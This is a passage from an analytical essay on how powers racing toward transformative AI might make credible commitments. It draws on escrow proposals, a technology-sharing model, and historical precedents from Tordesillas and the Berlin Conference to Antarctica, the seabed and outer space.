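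A government's intentions can also change. A president who honestly intends restraint may lose an election, or lose interest in restraint once the country has overwhelming power. In Patell and Guest's model, a rival refrains from war only if the chance of such a change is at most c/L, where c is the rival's loss from war and L is its loss if the United States turned on it. If c is a fifth of L, the rival can tolerate a 20% chance that American intentions will change.

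Some of their proposals need no new technology. The United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how its AI systems should behave, or give Congress more say over secret weapons programmes and the use of force. These rules would need careful definitions, however. A 2014 bill on war powers defined a significant armed conflict as combat that involves members of the armed forces and lasts more than a week. An AI-run first strike might involve no soldiers and end within hours, and so fall outside that definition.

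Escrow is a stronger version of the deposit. A third party would hold American assets and destroy or keep them if the United States broke its promise. If the third party had to return the assets on a fixed date, the United States could wait until then to break its promise. Patell and Guest therefore suggest keeping a large number of AI chips permanently in a country that the United States does not control. American companies could use the chips remotely, and the host could destroy them after a violation.

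The deposit might still fail to hold the winner to the deal. If AI made the economy double every year, a deposit equal to 10% of annual output would equal about 0.3% of annual output five years later. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as treasured historical artefacts. A dominant United States might also take its assets back by force, though it would have to attack the host and the rival at the same time.

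They do not expect these measures to fully reassure a rival that is sure the United States will gain a decisive advantage and abuse it. But most rivals would be less certain, and several measures together might make war look riskier than trusting the promise. That promise might have to last only until the rival caught up. A promise of a share of the long-term future has to last much longer, unless the winner hands over enough early on for the loser to defend the rest of its share.

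### Buying off a laggard with technology

A leader could also pay its rival not to race, but cash creates a commitment problem on both sides. If the leader pays everything at once, the rival can take the money and keep racing. If the leader pays in instalments, it will stop paying once the rival is too far behind to threaten it.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, examines a deal in which the leader compensates the laggard with technology instead. In its model, two states make AI discoveries at random, and any new discovery by the more advanced state might be transformative AI. Ordinary discoveries are useful too, but research sometimes causes accidents that hurt both states. Under the deal, the laggard stops its own research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it passes on an older one, so the gap between them stays the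 same. If either side cheats, the race resumes.

The laggard always stays close enough to race again, so the leader has a continuing reason to share. Whether both sides keep the deal depends on the gap. In one of Stafford and Trager's worked cases, where losing the race is very costly, only a lead of exactly two discoveries works:

| Leader's lead | Does the laggard keep the deal? | Does the leader keep the deal? |
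|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | No | Yes |
| 2 discoveries | Yes | Yes |
| 3 or more | Yes | No |

A laggard only one discovery behind has too good a chance of overtaking to accept a deal, while a leader three ahead feels safe enough to stop sharing. Under other assumptions, a deal can work over a wider range of gaps, or there may be no gap at which it works. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard far enough behind gives up without being offered anything in return.

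Stafford and Trager compare this with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states with nuclear weapons share civilian nuclear technology with states that agree not to build the bomb. About 40 countries could build one but only nine have, though protection by nuclear-armed allies also helps explain this. In extensions of the model, such a deal can survive even when neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

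The leader never shares the discovery that turns out to be transformative AI. In the worked case, that discovery arrives after 25 periods on average, and from then on the leader gains 1 per period while the laggard loses 4. The laggard accepts the deal because it would probably have lost the race anyway and it receives useful technology before then. After the transition, it has no threat it could use to demand more.

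## How empires divided newly reachable land, from Tordesillas to Berlin

European empires several times divided land that their ships and explorers had only just reached. Spain and Portugal did so in 1494 and 1529, and the powers that met in Berlin in 1884 set rules for claiming the coasts of Africa. Nobody has yet had to divide the resources that transformative AI might open up, but these earlier deals offer a rough test of whether more powerful parties get larger shares, whether parties agree more easily before they know what they are dividing, and whether a deal can hold against powers that rise later. The comparison is limited because people already lived on nearly all of this land, and no empire expected to gain permanent control of everything.

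### Tordesillas, 1494

In March 1493, storms drove Christopher Columbus into a Portuguese river on his way home from his first Atlantic voyage. King John II of Portugal told him that the lands he had found belonged to Portugal under an earlier treaty with Spain, according to *European Treaties bearing on the History of the United States* (Davenport, 1917).

Spain and Portugal each had something to fall back on if talks failed. Spain had the new route and the support of Pope Alexander VI, a Spaniard. In 1493 he drew a north–south line 100 leagues (about 640 km) west of the Azores and Cape Verde Islands. Only Spain could trade, claim land or even sail west of it. Portugal held both groups of islands and, according to World History Encyclopedia's *Treaty of Tordesillas*, had the stronger navy, so a war at sea might have cut Spain off from the lands Columbus had found.

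John wanted the line about halfway between the Cape Verde Islands and Columbus's discoveries, because he was sure important lands lay in between. Spain agreed, and on 7 June 1494 the two crowns signed a treaty at Tordesillas that put the line 370 leagues west of the islands. Portugal would own what it discovered to the east and Spain what it discovered to the west, and a crown that found land on the other's side had to hand it over. Spanish ships were still exploring, so one clause let Spain keep any discoveries they made around the time of the signing that lay more than 250 leagues west of the islands.

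The new line fell at about 46° W and gave Portugal a claim to Brazil, although no European is known to have seen Brazil by then. The two governments couldn't locate the line. They agreed to send ships with equal numbers of pilots and astrologers to find it within ten months, but the expedition never took place. Maps from the early 1500s put Newfoundland on the Portuguese side, though it lies several degrees west of the line, on the Spanish side.

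No other European king took part in the treaty, and neither crown considered the people living in the lands they were dividing. Columbus never accepted the new line, because it took away part of the region where Spain had promised him rights.

### Zaragoza, 1529

Both governments came to assume that the line continued around the far side of the world. This began to matter after 1512, when Portuguese ships reached the Moluccas, the spice islands in what is now Indonesia. Spain claimed the islands too. Talks began in 1522, and a conference at Badajoz in 1524 ended without a decision because nobody could measure longitude well enough to prove which side of the line the islands were on.

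Portugal had the stronger position in the Moluccas, with a fortress there and a regular route home. Spanish ships could reach the islands from the east, but getting back to Mexico was almost impossible, as Guampedia's *Treaty of Zaragoza* explains. Spain's ruler, the Emperor Charles V, also urgently needed money for his war with France and his planned journey to Italy to be crowned. But he could still make trouble for Portugal, because he had another fleet preparing to sail and had tried to interest Henry VIII of England in buying the islands.

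In April 1529, Portugal agreed to pay Charles 350,000 ducats for his claim to the Moluccas and everything else up to a new line 17 degrees east of them. Spain could recover the claim at any time by repaying the full amount. Portugal could also ask for a panel of astrologers and pilots to decide who owned the islands. If the panel ruled for Portugal, Spain would have to return the money within four years. Portugal paid the first 150,000 ducats in early June.

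The price alone is not enough to work out Spain's odds of winning the islands. In the simple case where shares match the odds, the price would be Spain's chance of winning multiplied by the islands' value. A price of 350,000 ducats could then mean a 35% chance of islands worth a million ducats or a 10% chance of islands worth 3.5 million. Charles's need for cash probably also lowered the price.

Modern geography suggests that Portugal did not need to pay anything. A line at 46° W continues on the far side of the world at 134° E, and the Moluccas lie at about 127° E, in Portugal's half. Portugal had weakened its own case in 1494, because moving the line 270 leagues west in the Atlantic also moved its far side about 15 degrees west, towards the islands. According to notes on the treaty from the Habele Institute, Portugal had overlooked this effect.

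The Moluccas' own rulers took no part in the deal. Charles made it against the wishes of the Cortes, Castile's parliament, after promising it that he would not give up the islands. Portugal at first insisted on the parliament's approval, then settled for an opinion from Charles's lawyers that he did not need it. In 1548 the Cortes was still asking to buy the islands back, even if that brought only six years of the spice trade.

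Spain kept the money but settled the Philippines, which lay on Portugal's side of the line. A first expedition failed in 1542–43, and another succeeded in the 1560s. Portugal protested both times without success. This was a commitment problem of the kind described in the previous section, because Portugal had already paid and could not easily make Spain leave. The dispute lapsed in 1580, when Spain's king also became king of Portugal, and resumed after the two kingdoms separated in 1640. In 1750 the two kingdoms cancelled both lines, and Spain kept the Philippines. By then Portuguese settlers in Brazil had also moved far beyond the line of 1494.

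### How France, England and the Netherlands treated the lines

French captains were trading regularly with Brazil before 1515 and had sailed as far as Sumatra by 1529. According to a story repeated in Guampedia's *Treaty of Tordesillas*, King Francis I demanded to see the part of Adam's will that excluded him from the new lands. In 1559, French and Spanish negotiators reached an unwritten understanding that their peace treaty would not apply west of an agreed meridian or south of the Tropic of Cancer. French ships could go there at their own risk, and fighting there would not count as breaking the peace.

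England argued from 1555 that its subjects could visit any part of the Indies that Spain did not actually hold. When the two countries made peace in 1604, they chose wording so ambiguous that England read it as admitting English traders and Spain read it as excluding them. The Dutch did better, with a truce in 1609 that let them trade for twelve years in places Spain did not hold. In 1648, after another long war, Spain publicly recognised the Dutch right to trade and own territory in both the East and West Indies, the first time it had done so for another nation.

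But Davenport also records several occasions when powers that had not signed the treaty gave way. France gave up its trade in the Indies in a truce of 1556. In 1585, French Catholic leaders who depended on Spanish support promised to stop French voyages there. Even Francis I wavered, partly because he sometimes needed Portugal's friendship and partly because his admiral was taking Portuguese money. Spain did not formally let anyone else in until 154 years after Tordesillas, so the line, or the force behind it, had long delayed Spain's rivals.

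Signing a treaty with Spain did not stop Portugal from helping Spain's enemies. In 1536, Portugal let French raiders use its harbours to attack Spanish treasure ships, apparently in the hope that the raiders would leave Portuguese ships alone. The French, English and Dutch objected less to monopolies than to being excluded from them. Once they had won land and trade of their own, they tried to keep others out.

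How well these divisions held therefore depended more on the signatories' strength than on the treaties themselves. Similarly, a deal between the United States and China to divide the resources of the long-term future might hold for generations against countries that had not signed it, but only while the two could keep those countries from catching up.

### Berlin and the treaties that followed

As late as the 1870s, most European colonies in Africa were small trading posts on the coast. Then France, Portugal and King Leopold II of Belgium began competing for the mouth of the Congo, and other powers feared being left out. Germany invited them to a conference in Berlin, which ran from 15 November 1884 to 26 February 1885. Its aims were free trade in the Congo basin and free navigation on the main rivers, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *General Act of the Berlin West Africa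 Conference, 26 February 1885*. Fourteen states took part, and none represented the African rulers whose land was at stake.

Without an agreement, the powers risked fighting over territory whose value they did not know. The conference reduced that risk with two rules. Under Article 34, quoted in Afrolegends' *The Berlin Conference 1884* (2017), a power that took new land on the African coast had to notify the others so that they could object. Article 35 required it to establish enough authority there to protect existing rights. This second rule, which became known as effective occupation, resembles England's old argument that Spain owned only what it actually held.

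Britain now had the most to lose from such an argument. An encyclopedia article, *Berlin Conference*, says that the British feared a rule requiring effective occupation for all their colonial claims. The final rule covered only the coasts. Lumen Learning's *The General Act of the Conference* notes that European powers later claimed land in the interior without showing that they occupied it.

Many people believe that the conference drew Africa's borders. Paine, Qiu and Ricart-Huguet (2024), in *Endogenous Colonial Borders*, tested this by tracing the history of all 107 borders between African colonies. They found that the powers drew most of them later:

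| | 1887 | 1895 | 1902 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borders that existed in some form | 31% | 55% | 70% |
| Borders in their final form | 7% | 25% | 36% |
| Interior land claimed by Europeans | 22% | 58% | 90% |

Half of the African borders first appeared in 1891 or later, and half took their final form in 1908 or later. The Berlin conference set borders only for Leopold's Congo Free State, and the powers later changed most of those. Pairs of powers divided much of the land by treaty, as Britain and France did in 1889, Britain and Germany in 1890, and Britain and Portugal in 1891.

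In these negotiations, a European power usually supported its claim with a treaty signed by an African ruler. Britain signed an average of 0.9 such treaties a year from 1808 to 1883, and 59 a year over the next ten years. The powers accepted that a treaty covered all the land under the ruler who signed it, so each had a reason to find out exactly how far that land extended.

As a result, many colonial borders followed older ones. Paine and colleagues judge that earlier political frontiers directly affected 66 of the 107 borders, and that the frontiers of African states affected 47. These counts depend on their reading of the historical record, but a separate statistical test supports the same conclusion. For that test, Paine and colleagues divided the continent into more than 10,000 squares, each about 55 km across. Allowing for geography and other factors, a square on the edge of an earlier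 African state had a 23.8% chance of containing a colonial border, compared with 14.2% for other squares. For squares entirely inside such a state, the chance was 6.6%.

African rulers therefore influenced where the borders went, even though none of them attended the Berlin conference. Europeans needed their signatures as evidence against rival European claims. But the rulers received little in return. Even if a treaty kept a kingdom within a single colony, it usually took away the ruler's control over foreign affairs, and with it the kingdom's independence.

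Peoples without a central state had even less protection. ZME Science quotes the researchers' warning that the borders often split ethnic groups and did clear harm. Some lines may also have been close to random. *African Borders*, from the African Economic History Network, gives the straight border between Kenya and Tanzania as a possible example.

### Whether shares followed power

An empire's share depended less on its overall strength than on whether it could reach a particular place and stay there. Charles V ruled far more of Europe than the King of Portugal did, but he sold his claim to the Moluccas because Portugal could hold the islands and he could not. The treaty gave the Philippines to Portugal, but Spain kept them by settling there.

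In 1890 Britain threatened Portugal with force and made it withdraw from land between the Portuguese colonies of Angola and Mozambique. Ethiopia stayed independent after its army defeated an Italian invasion in 1896. Germany had hosted the Berlin conference, but after it lost the First World War, Britain and France divided most of its African colonies between them. Germany's share had depended on its power at the time of the deal, and it lost that share when its power collapsed.

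Leopold is the strongest evidence on the other side, because he ruled a small country with no great army or navy and still gained one of the largest colonies in Africa. The great powers probably accepted this because he promised them free trade, and each preferred a weak neighbour in the Congo to a strong rival. Like the staple faction in Tomasik's example, he had something to offer the stronger parties.

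The Pope's line is harder to explain by force, since he had no fleet to defend it, yet Portugal bargained over how far to move the line rather than ignoring it. Paine and colleagues offer an explanation that fits both periods. Rivals may prefer many different divisions to a war, so they need an obvious way to choose among them. In Africa the European powers often chose rivers, lakes and old frontiers, and in the Atlantic they started from the Pope's line and looked for a halfway point.

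On this view, power limits which deals are possible, and the parties often choose among them by custom or convenience. A trailing party can therefore gain something from a convenient dividing line or a widely accepted principle, at least while the leader is unsure of winning.

### Whether ignorance made agreement easier

Tordesillas is the best example in favor of agreeing early. Spain gave up 270 leagues of what seemed to be mostly open ocean, only fifteen months after Columbus returned. It would surely have resisted more if it had known Brazil was there. By the time of the dispute over the Moluccas, both crowns knew how valuable the islands were, and agreement took seven years and a large payment.

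Not knowing what the new lands were worth may have helped the two crowns to agree, but ignorance also made agreement harder. The first round of talks, in August 1493, failed because Portugal's ambassadors did not know what Spain had found. Because neither crown knew where the boundary ran, they argued about it for the next two and a half centuries. The Moluccas dispute lasted so long partly because nobody could tell which side of the line the islands were on.

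Africa counts against the claim more directly. In 1885, Europeans knew very little about the interior and settled almost none of its borders. They agreed on most of them later, as they learned about the land and the states on it. The Congo Free State was the one colony whose borders they sketched at the start, mostly as straight lines. The powers later moved many of these lines to rivers, lakes and the frontiers of African states. In the 1890s, for example, Germany learned that part of the kingdom of Rwanda lay on the Congo's side of a straight border, and it successfully pressed for a new one along Lake Kivu and the Ruzizi river.

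Dividing long-term resources by percentage would only postpone such disputes. The two powers would still have to settle which stars and galaxies made up each share, and by then one power might be much better at reaching them.

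## Why Antarctica, the seabed and outer space were not simply carved up

In the second half of the twentieth century, governments became able to reach the interior of Antarctica, the deep seabed and outer space. None of these regions had a native population or a government. The strongest powers could have divided them as earlier empires divided Africa, but they agreed either to postpone the question of ownership or to rule it out. They may have acted on principle, feared a conflict, or been too evenly matched for anyone to win. They may also have thought there was little worth taking. If so, their restraint is weak evidence of how they would treat resources of enormous value.

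### Antarctica's frozen claims

By the 1950s, seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica: Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom. The British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlapped, and in 1952 Argentine forces fired over the heads of a British party landing at Hope Bay. The United States and the Soviet Union made no claims and recognised none. But each kept a "basis of claim" (Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty, 2020), so it could cite its past exploration if it wanted territory later.

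These nine countries signed the Antarctic Treaty in December 1959, together with Belgium, Japan and South Africa. Article IV preserves each country's legal position. Under the official text, published by the United Nations, a country that signs does not give up its claim, weaken its basis for one, or have to recognise a rival's. The rest of the article, reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The Antarctic Treaty*, provides that while the treaty is in force, nothing a country does can support or undermine a claim, and no country may make a new claim or enlarge an old one.

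Article IV removed a reason to race, because a new base no longer strengthened a country's territorial claim. It works much like the earlier idea of basing shares on the parties' past odds, except that the twelve countries did not have to agree on the shares.

The United States gave up the chance to claim the only large unclaimed sector, much of which its explorers had mapped. The Soviet Union gave up the right to make any claim while the treaty lasted. Both also accepted inspections of their stations by other members and a ban on military bases and nuclear explosions. In return, they kept their potential claims and could work anywhere on the continent. The Americans had a station at the South Pole, where most of the claims meet, and the Soviet Union had several in the Australian sector. Decisions required consensus, so each power also had a veto.

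The balance of power and the damage a conflict would have done explain much of why Antarctica was not simply carved up. Australia could not have evicted the Soviet Union, and an American claim would have annoyed several American allies without removing the Soviet stations. Nobody knew of a mineral deposit worth mining. Principle mattered less, although the signatories valued open scientific research. In the 1980s Malaysia led a campaign at the United Nations to treat Antarctica as the property of all humanity. The treaty's members refused to hand over control but admitted India, Brazil and China as voting members.

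The treaty also allowed any voting member to call for a review after 30 years. Forethought suggests that this arguably made agreement possible, because the signatories did not know how valuable Antarctic resources would turn out to be. When the date arrived in 1991, nobody asked for a review, and the treaty stayed in force because it had no expiry date.

### The ban on Antarctic mining

The oil shocks of the 1970s made governments more interested in what might lie under Antarctica. In 1988 the treaty's members adopted a convention that would have allowed mining under strict rules. Australia and France refused to sign it the next year, which stopped it from taking effect. In 1991 the members instead signed an environmental protocol that bans all mineral activity except scientific research. It entered into force in 1998.

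People often describe the ban as expiring in 2048, but it has no end date. Until then, the voting members can change it only unanimously. From 2048, any of them can call a review conference. Lifting the ban would then take:

- a majority of all the protocol's members, including three-quarters of the 26 countries that had a vote in 1991;
- ratification by three-quarters of the current voting members, including all 26 of those countries;
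- a binding set of rules on mining, already in force.

Countries have one way out, which the United States insisted on. If a conference adopts a change and it has not taken effect within three years, any country can give notice and leave two years later. The earliest such exit would be around 2053, and a country that wanted to mine would first have to win the conference vote.

Principle played a larger part in the mining ban than in the 1959 treaty, since Australia and France rejected a convention that would have let them mine. The ban also cost little money, because ice about two kilometres thick covers most of the continent and oil and metals are easier to extract elsewhere. For an investor who discounts the future at 5% a year, a profit of $1 billion fifty years away is worth only about $87 million today. The ban has held so far, but no company has had to give up a profitable Antarctic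 mine because none has had one.

### How the powers shared the seabed on paper

Parts of the deep ocean floor are covered in potato-sized nodules that contain manganese, nickel, cobalt and copper. In 1967 Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, Arvid Pardo, proposed that the seabed beyond national waters should belong to everyone. The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention adopted his idea, making this seabed and its minerals "the common heritage of mankind", which no state can own. It also created the International Seabed Authority to manage mining for the benefit of all.

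The Convention divides mining sites the way two children might share a cake, with one cutting and the other choosing. A company that wants to mine must find an area large enough for two mines and divide it into halves of equal estimated value. The Authority then picks one half to reserve for developing countries or for its own mining company, the Enterprise. If the company divided the area unevenly, it would risk being left with the worse half. The rule therefore gives countries that cannot explore the seabed a fair share of the sites, even if they don't know what the nodules are worth.

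A site is of little use without the technology to mine it, so the original Convention required mining companies to sell their technology to the Enterprise on fair terms. It also limited seabed production to protect countries with mines on land, and it let a later conference change the mining rules by a three-quarters vote, even for countries that objected. President Reagan refused to sign, and Britain and West Germany also stayed out.

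Developing countries had the votes to write these rules, but they could not make industrial states join. Without those states, the Authority would have had little money and few companies to regulate. In 1994, shortly before the Convention took effect, a new agreement removed the compulsory sale of technology and the production limits but kept the rule on reserved sites. It also guaranteed the country with the largest economy, the United States, a seat on the Authority's governing council, and let small groups of important states block decisions. Before anyone had mined the international seabed commercially, developing countries had lost much of what they won in 1982.

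Most industrial states then joined, but the United States did not. It signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate has never given the Convention the two-thirds vote it needs. In 2012, 34 of the 100 senators declared their opposition, just enough to block it. A government may therefore negotiate the changes it wanted and still be unable to get its own country to join.

Low expected value seems to best explain the sharing. The same Convention gave coastal states exclusive rights to resources within 200 nautical miles of their shores, and in some places further out. Those areas contain most of the world's offshore oil and supply most of its fish catch. Perkins Coie's *Critical Minerals At A Critical Point* (2026) puts the area left to the Authority at about 54% of the world's oceans. Governments thus divided the part that was already profitable and shared the rest. If they had been acting mainly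 on principle, they should have shared the oil as well.

### What the United States has licensed since 2025

In 1980 the United States passed its own law, the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act, which allows American companies to mine in international waters. Congress meant it to serve until the country joined a treaty. The law also taxed the minerals to raise money to share with other countries, but the tax expired before there was anything to share. Perera (2026), in *The Ore Without a Common Court*, points out that it lapsed in June 1990, while the right to apply for a mining permit had no end date.

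Companies barely used the law for decades. According to Greenberg Traurig's *NOAA Finalizes Changes to Deep Seabed Mining Regulations*, poor economics and a lack of technology and environmental data limited demand for permits. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14285 to speed up seabed mining. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which runs the permit system, has since let companies apply for an exploration licence and a mining permit together.

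The most advanced applicant is the American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm. Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) reports that the subsidiary wants to mine 65,000 square kilometres of the Pacific seabed. Two of its sister companies, sponsored by Nauru and Tonga, have contracts with the Authority to explore sites that overlap part of that area, so the same corporate group is working both inside and outside the international system.

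Approval has been slower than some headlines suggest. In July 2026, NOAA's *Deep Seabed Hard Minerals Mining* listed no commercial permits and only two exploration licences, both held by Lockheed Martin since 1984. NOAA had certified in the spring that The Metals Company's applications met the legal requirements, which is a step towards a licence but does not allow any work. Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reports that in November the company expected a decision on both its licence and its mining permit by mid-December. Van Dyke's *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months* reports that a NOAA official gave a slower timetable, promising the first mining permit within 12 months.

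The United States also held its first auction of deep-sea mineral leases in November, but in its own waters near American Samoa, where the Authority has no jurisdiction. Tomassoni (2026), in *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*, reports a bid of $6 million for 31.5 million acres, or about 19 cents an acre. Common Dreams' *Defying Judge and Risking 'Irreversible' Biodiversity Loss* reports that this was the only bid and the minimum allowed. This suggests that companies are not rushing to claim the seabed, though the price is only a rough guide to what the minerals are worth, because the leases cover exploration and not extraction, and a judge had ruled against the environmental review three days earlier.

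Meanwhile, the Authority has no rules under which anyone could start mining. Its 172 members ended their 2026 assembly without agreeing on any, and more than 45 countries now want a moratorium, dpa-AFX's *Tiefseebergbau* (2026) reports. This delay makes the American route more attractive. Suppose that a mine would earn 100 and the Authority would take 10 of it. A company that goes ahead under American law keeps the full 100, but it risks earning nothing if foreign courts or buyers refuse to accept that it owns the nodules. If it discounts the future at 5% a year, it does better under American law as long as that risk is below these limits:

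| Wait for the Authority's rules | Value today of mining under them | Highest risk at which going alone pays |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 10% |
| 5 years | 70.5 | 29% |
| 10 years | 55.3 | 45% |
| 20 years | 33.9 | 66% |

Countries that delay the rules to protect the seabed may therefore weaken the institution that is supposed to protect it. They could counter this by making the ore harder to sell, so that mining outside the institution becomes riskier.

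China opposes the American policy. *ISA moves to challenge US, curb mining race*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, warns of illegal plunder of humanity's common heritage. Chinese organisations hold more exploration contracts with the Authority than those of any other country, so China has a commercial as well as a principled reason to defend the system.

The rules against marine pollution might still bind a country that rejects the Convention's division of the seabed. Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, argues that they bind even countries outside the Convention, because they are also part of customary law. Sediment from a mine can drift well beyond the licensed area. Countries can more easily agree to prevent harm that spreads to everyone than to divide a prize, and the American and Chinese talks on AI have followed this pattern so far.

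### Outer space

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 resembles an early AI deal more closely. The United States and the Soviet Union were racing to put a person on the Moon, and neither could be sure of winning. They agreed that no nation could appropriate the Moon or any other part of space by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. This protected whichever country lost the race against the winner taking ownership of the Moon.

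The United States won the race to the Moon two years later. Its astronauts planted a flag, and Congress passed a law stating that the flag was not a territorial claim. The United States kept to the treaty even though no other country could send people to the Moon at the time, but it had little reason to break it. It knew of nothing on the Moon that it could bring home at a profit, and a claim would have started a quarrel with another nuclear power. A country can also leave the treaty with one year's notice, so the United States gave up little permanently by signing.

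The Outer Space Treaty did not settle whether a company could dig up part of the Moon and sell it. The Moon Agreement of 1979 tried to settle this by declaring lunar resources the common heritage of mankind. Its members promised to set up an international system to govern mining when it was about to become feasible. But the main space powers, the United States, the Soviet Union and China, did not join, and by 2024, after Saudi Arabia withdrew, the agreement had only 17 members.

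The United States, by contrast, passed a law in 2015 that lets its citizens own what they extract in space, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan later passed similar laws. In 2020 the United States and seven other countries signed the Artemis Accords, non-binding principles for exploring the Moon and beyond. The signatories affirm that extracting resources is not in itself national appropriation. Vietnam became the 78th signatory in October 2026, according to MeteoWeb's *Spazio* (2026). China and Russia have not signed and plan their own lunar base.

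Under this reading, whoever extracts a resource owns it, even though nobody can own the site it came from. Signatories can also set up "safety zones" around their operations, where others are expected to coordinate with them to avoid interference. This could matter most near the Moon's south pole, where both ice and long periods of sunlight are found in only a few places. The first country to build there might control a good site for decades without claiming the land. NASA reports that President Trump has directed it to build a Moon base, so this may soon become a practical question.

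### Whether restraint lasted once there was money to make

Nobody has yet mined Antarctica, the international seabed or the Moon for profit, so the main test of all three agreements is still to come. But each region has contained or bordered on a valuable resource that people could already use.

The contested part of space was the geostationary orbit, about 36,000 km above the equator, where a satellite stays over the same point on Earth. In 1976 eight equatorial countries claimed the parts of the orbit above them, and other countries ignored the claim. A United Nations agency, the International Telecommunication Union, coordinates the use of orbital positions and radio frequencies, mostly in the order countries apply. Developing countries feared that nothing would be left by the time they could afford satellites. In 1988 they won a plan that set aside at least one position for every member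 country. Early users still got most of the benefit, but latecomers were guaranteed a small share.

Countries fish in Antarctic waters for krill, the small crustaceans that whales and penguins eat. A commission of 26 countries and the European Union limits the catch in the main fishing area to 620,000 tonnes a year. The limit held in 2025, when the fleet reached it for the first time and the fishery closed early. But a separate rule that spread the catch over a wider area had lapsed the year before because the members could not agree to renew it.

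The commission that regulates Antarctic fishing decides by consensus, so a rule with no end date stays in force until every member agrees to change it. Its catch limit had no end date and survived, while its rule on spreading the catch across different areas expired. Similarly, the American tax on seabed minerals expired while the right to mine them remained. A trailing party in an AI deal should therefore want a guaranteed share that continues unless everyone agrees to change it. A promise to negotiate the shares later, like the one in the Moon Agreement, is worth much less.

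A deal between two powers about other stars would need to cover use as well as ownership. The Outer Space Treaty bans ownership of territory, but countries that want to mine in space have found a way to do so without owning any. Similarly, if the two powers agreed only not to claim sovereignty over other stars, the winner of the AI race could still collect nearly all of the stars' energy.

The restraint would also mean giving up more. At a 5% discount rate, a profit fifty years away is now worth about 9% of its eventual value, while one five years away is worth about 78%. A fast transition to transformative AI might leave only a few years between signing the deal and reaching the first new resources. Governments that care about the very distant future would hardly discount those resources at all.

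The other large difference is the balance of power. In Antarctica and on the Moon, each superpower had to expect that its rival could respond to any claim it made. On the seabed, even the United States cannot make other countries buy nodules that it mines unilaterally. An AI race winner that held a decisive strategic advantage would not face either limit.
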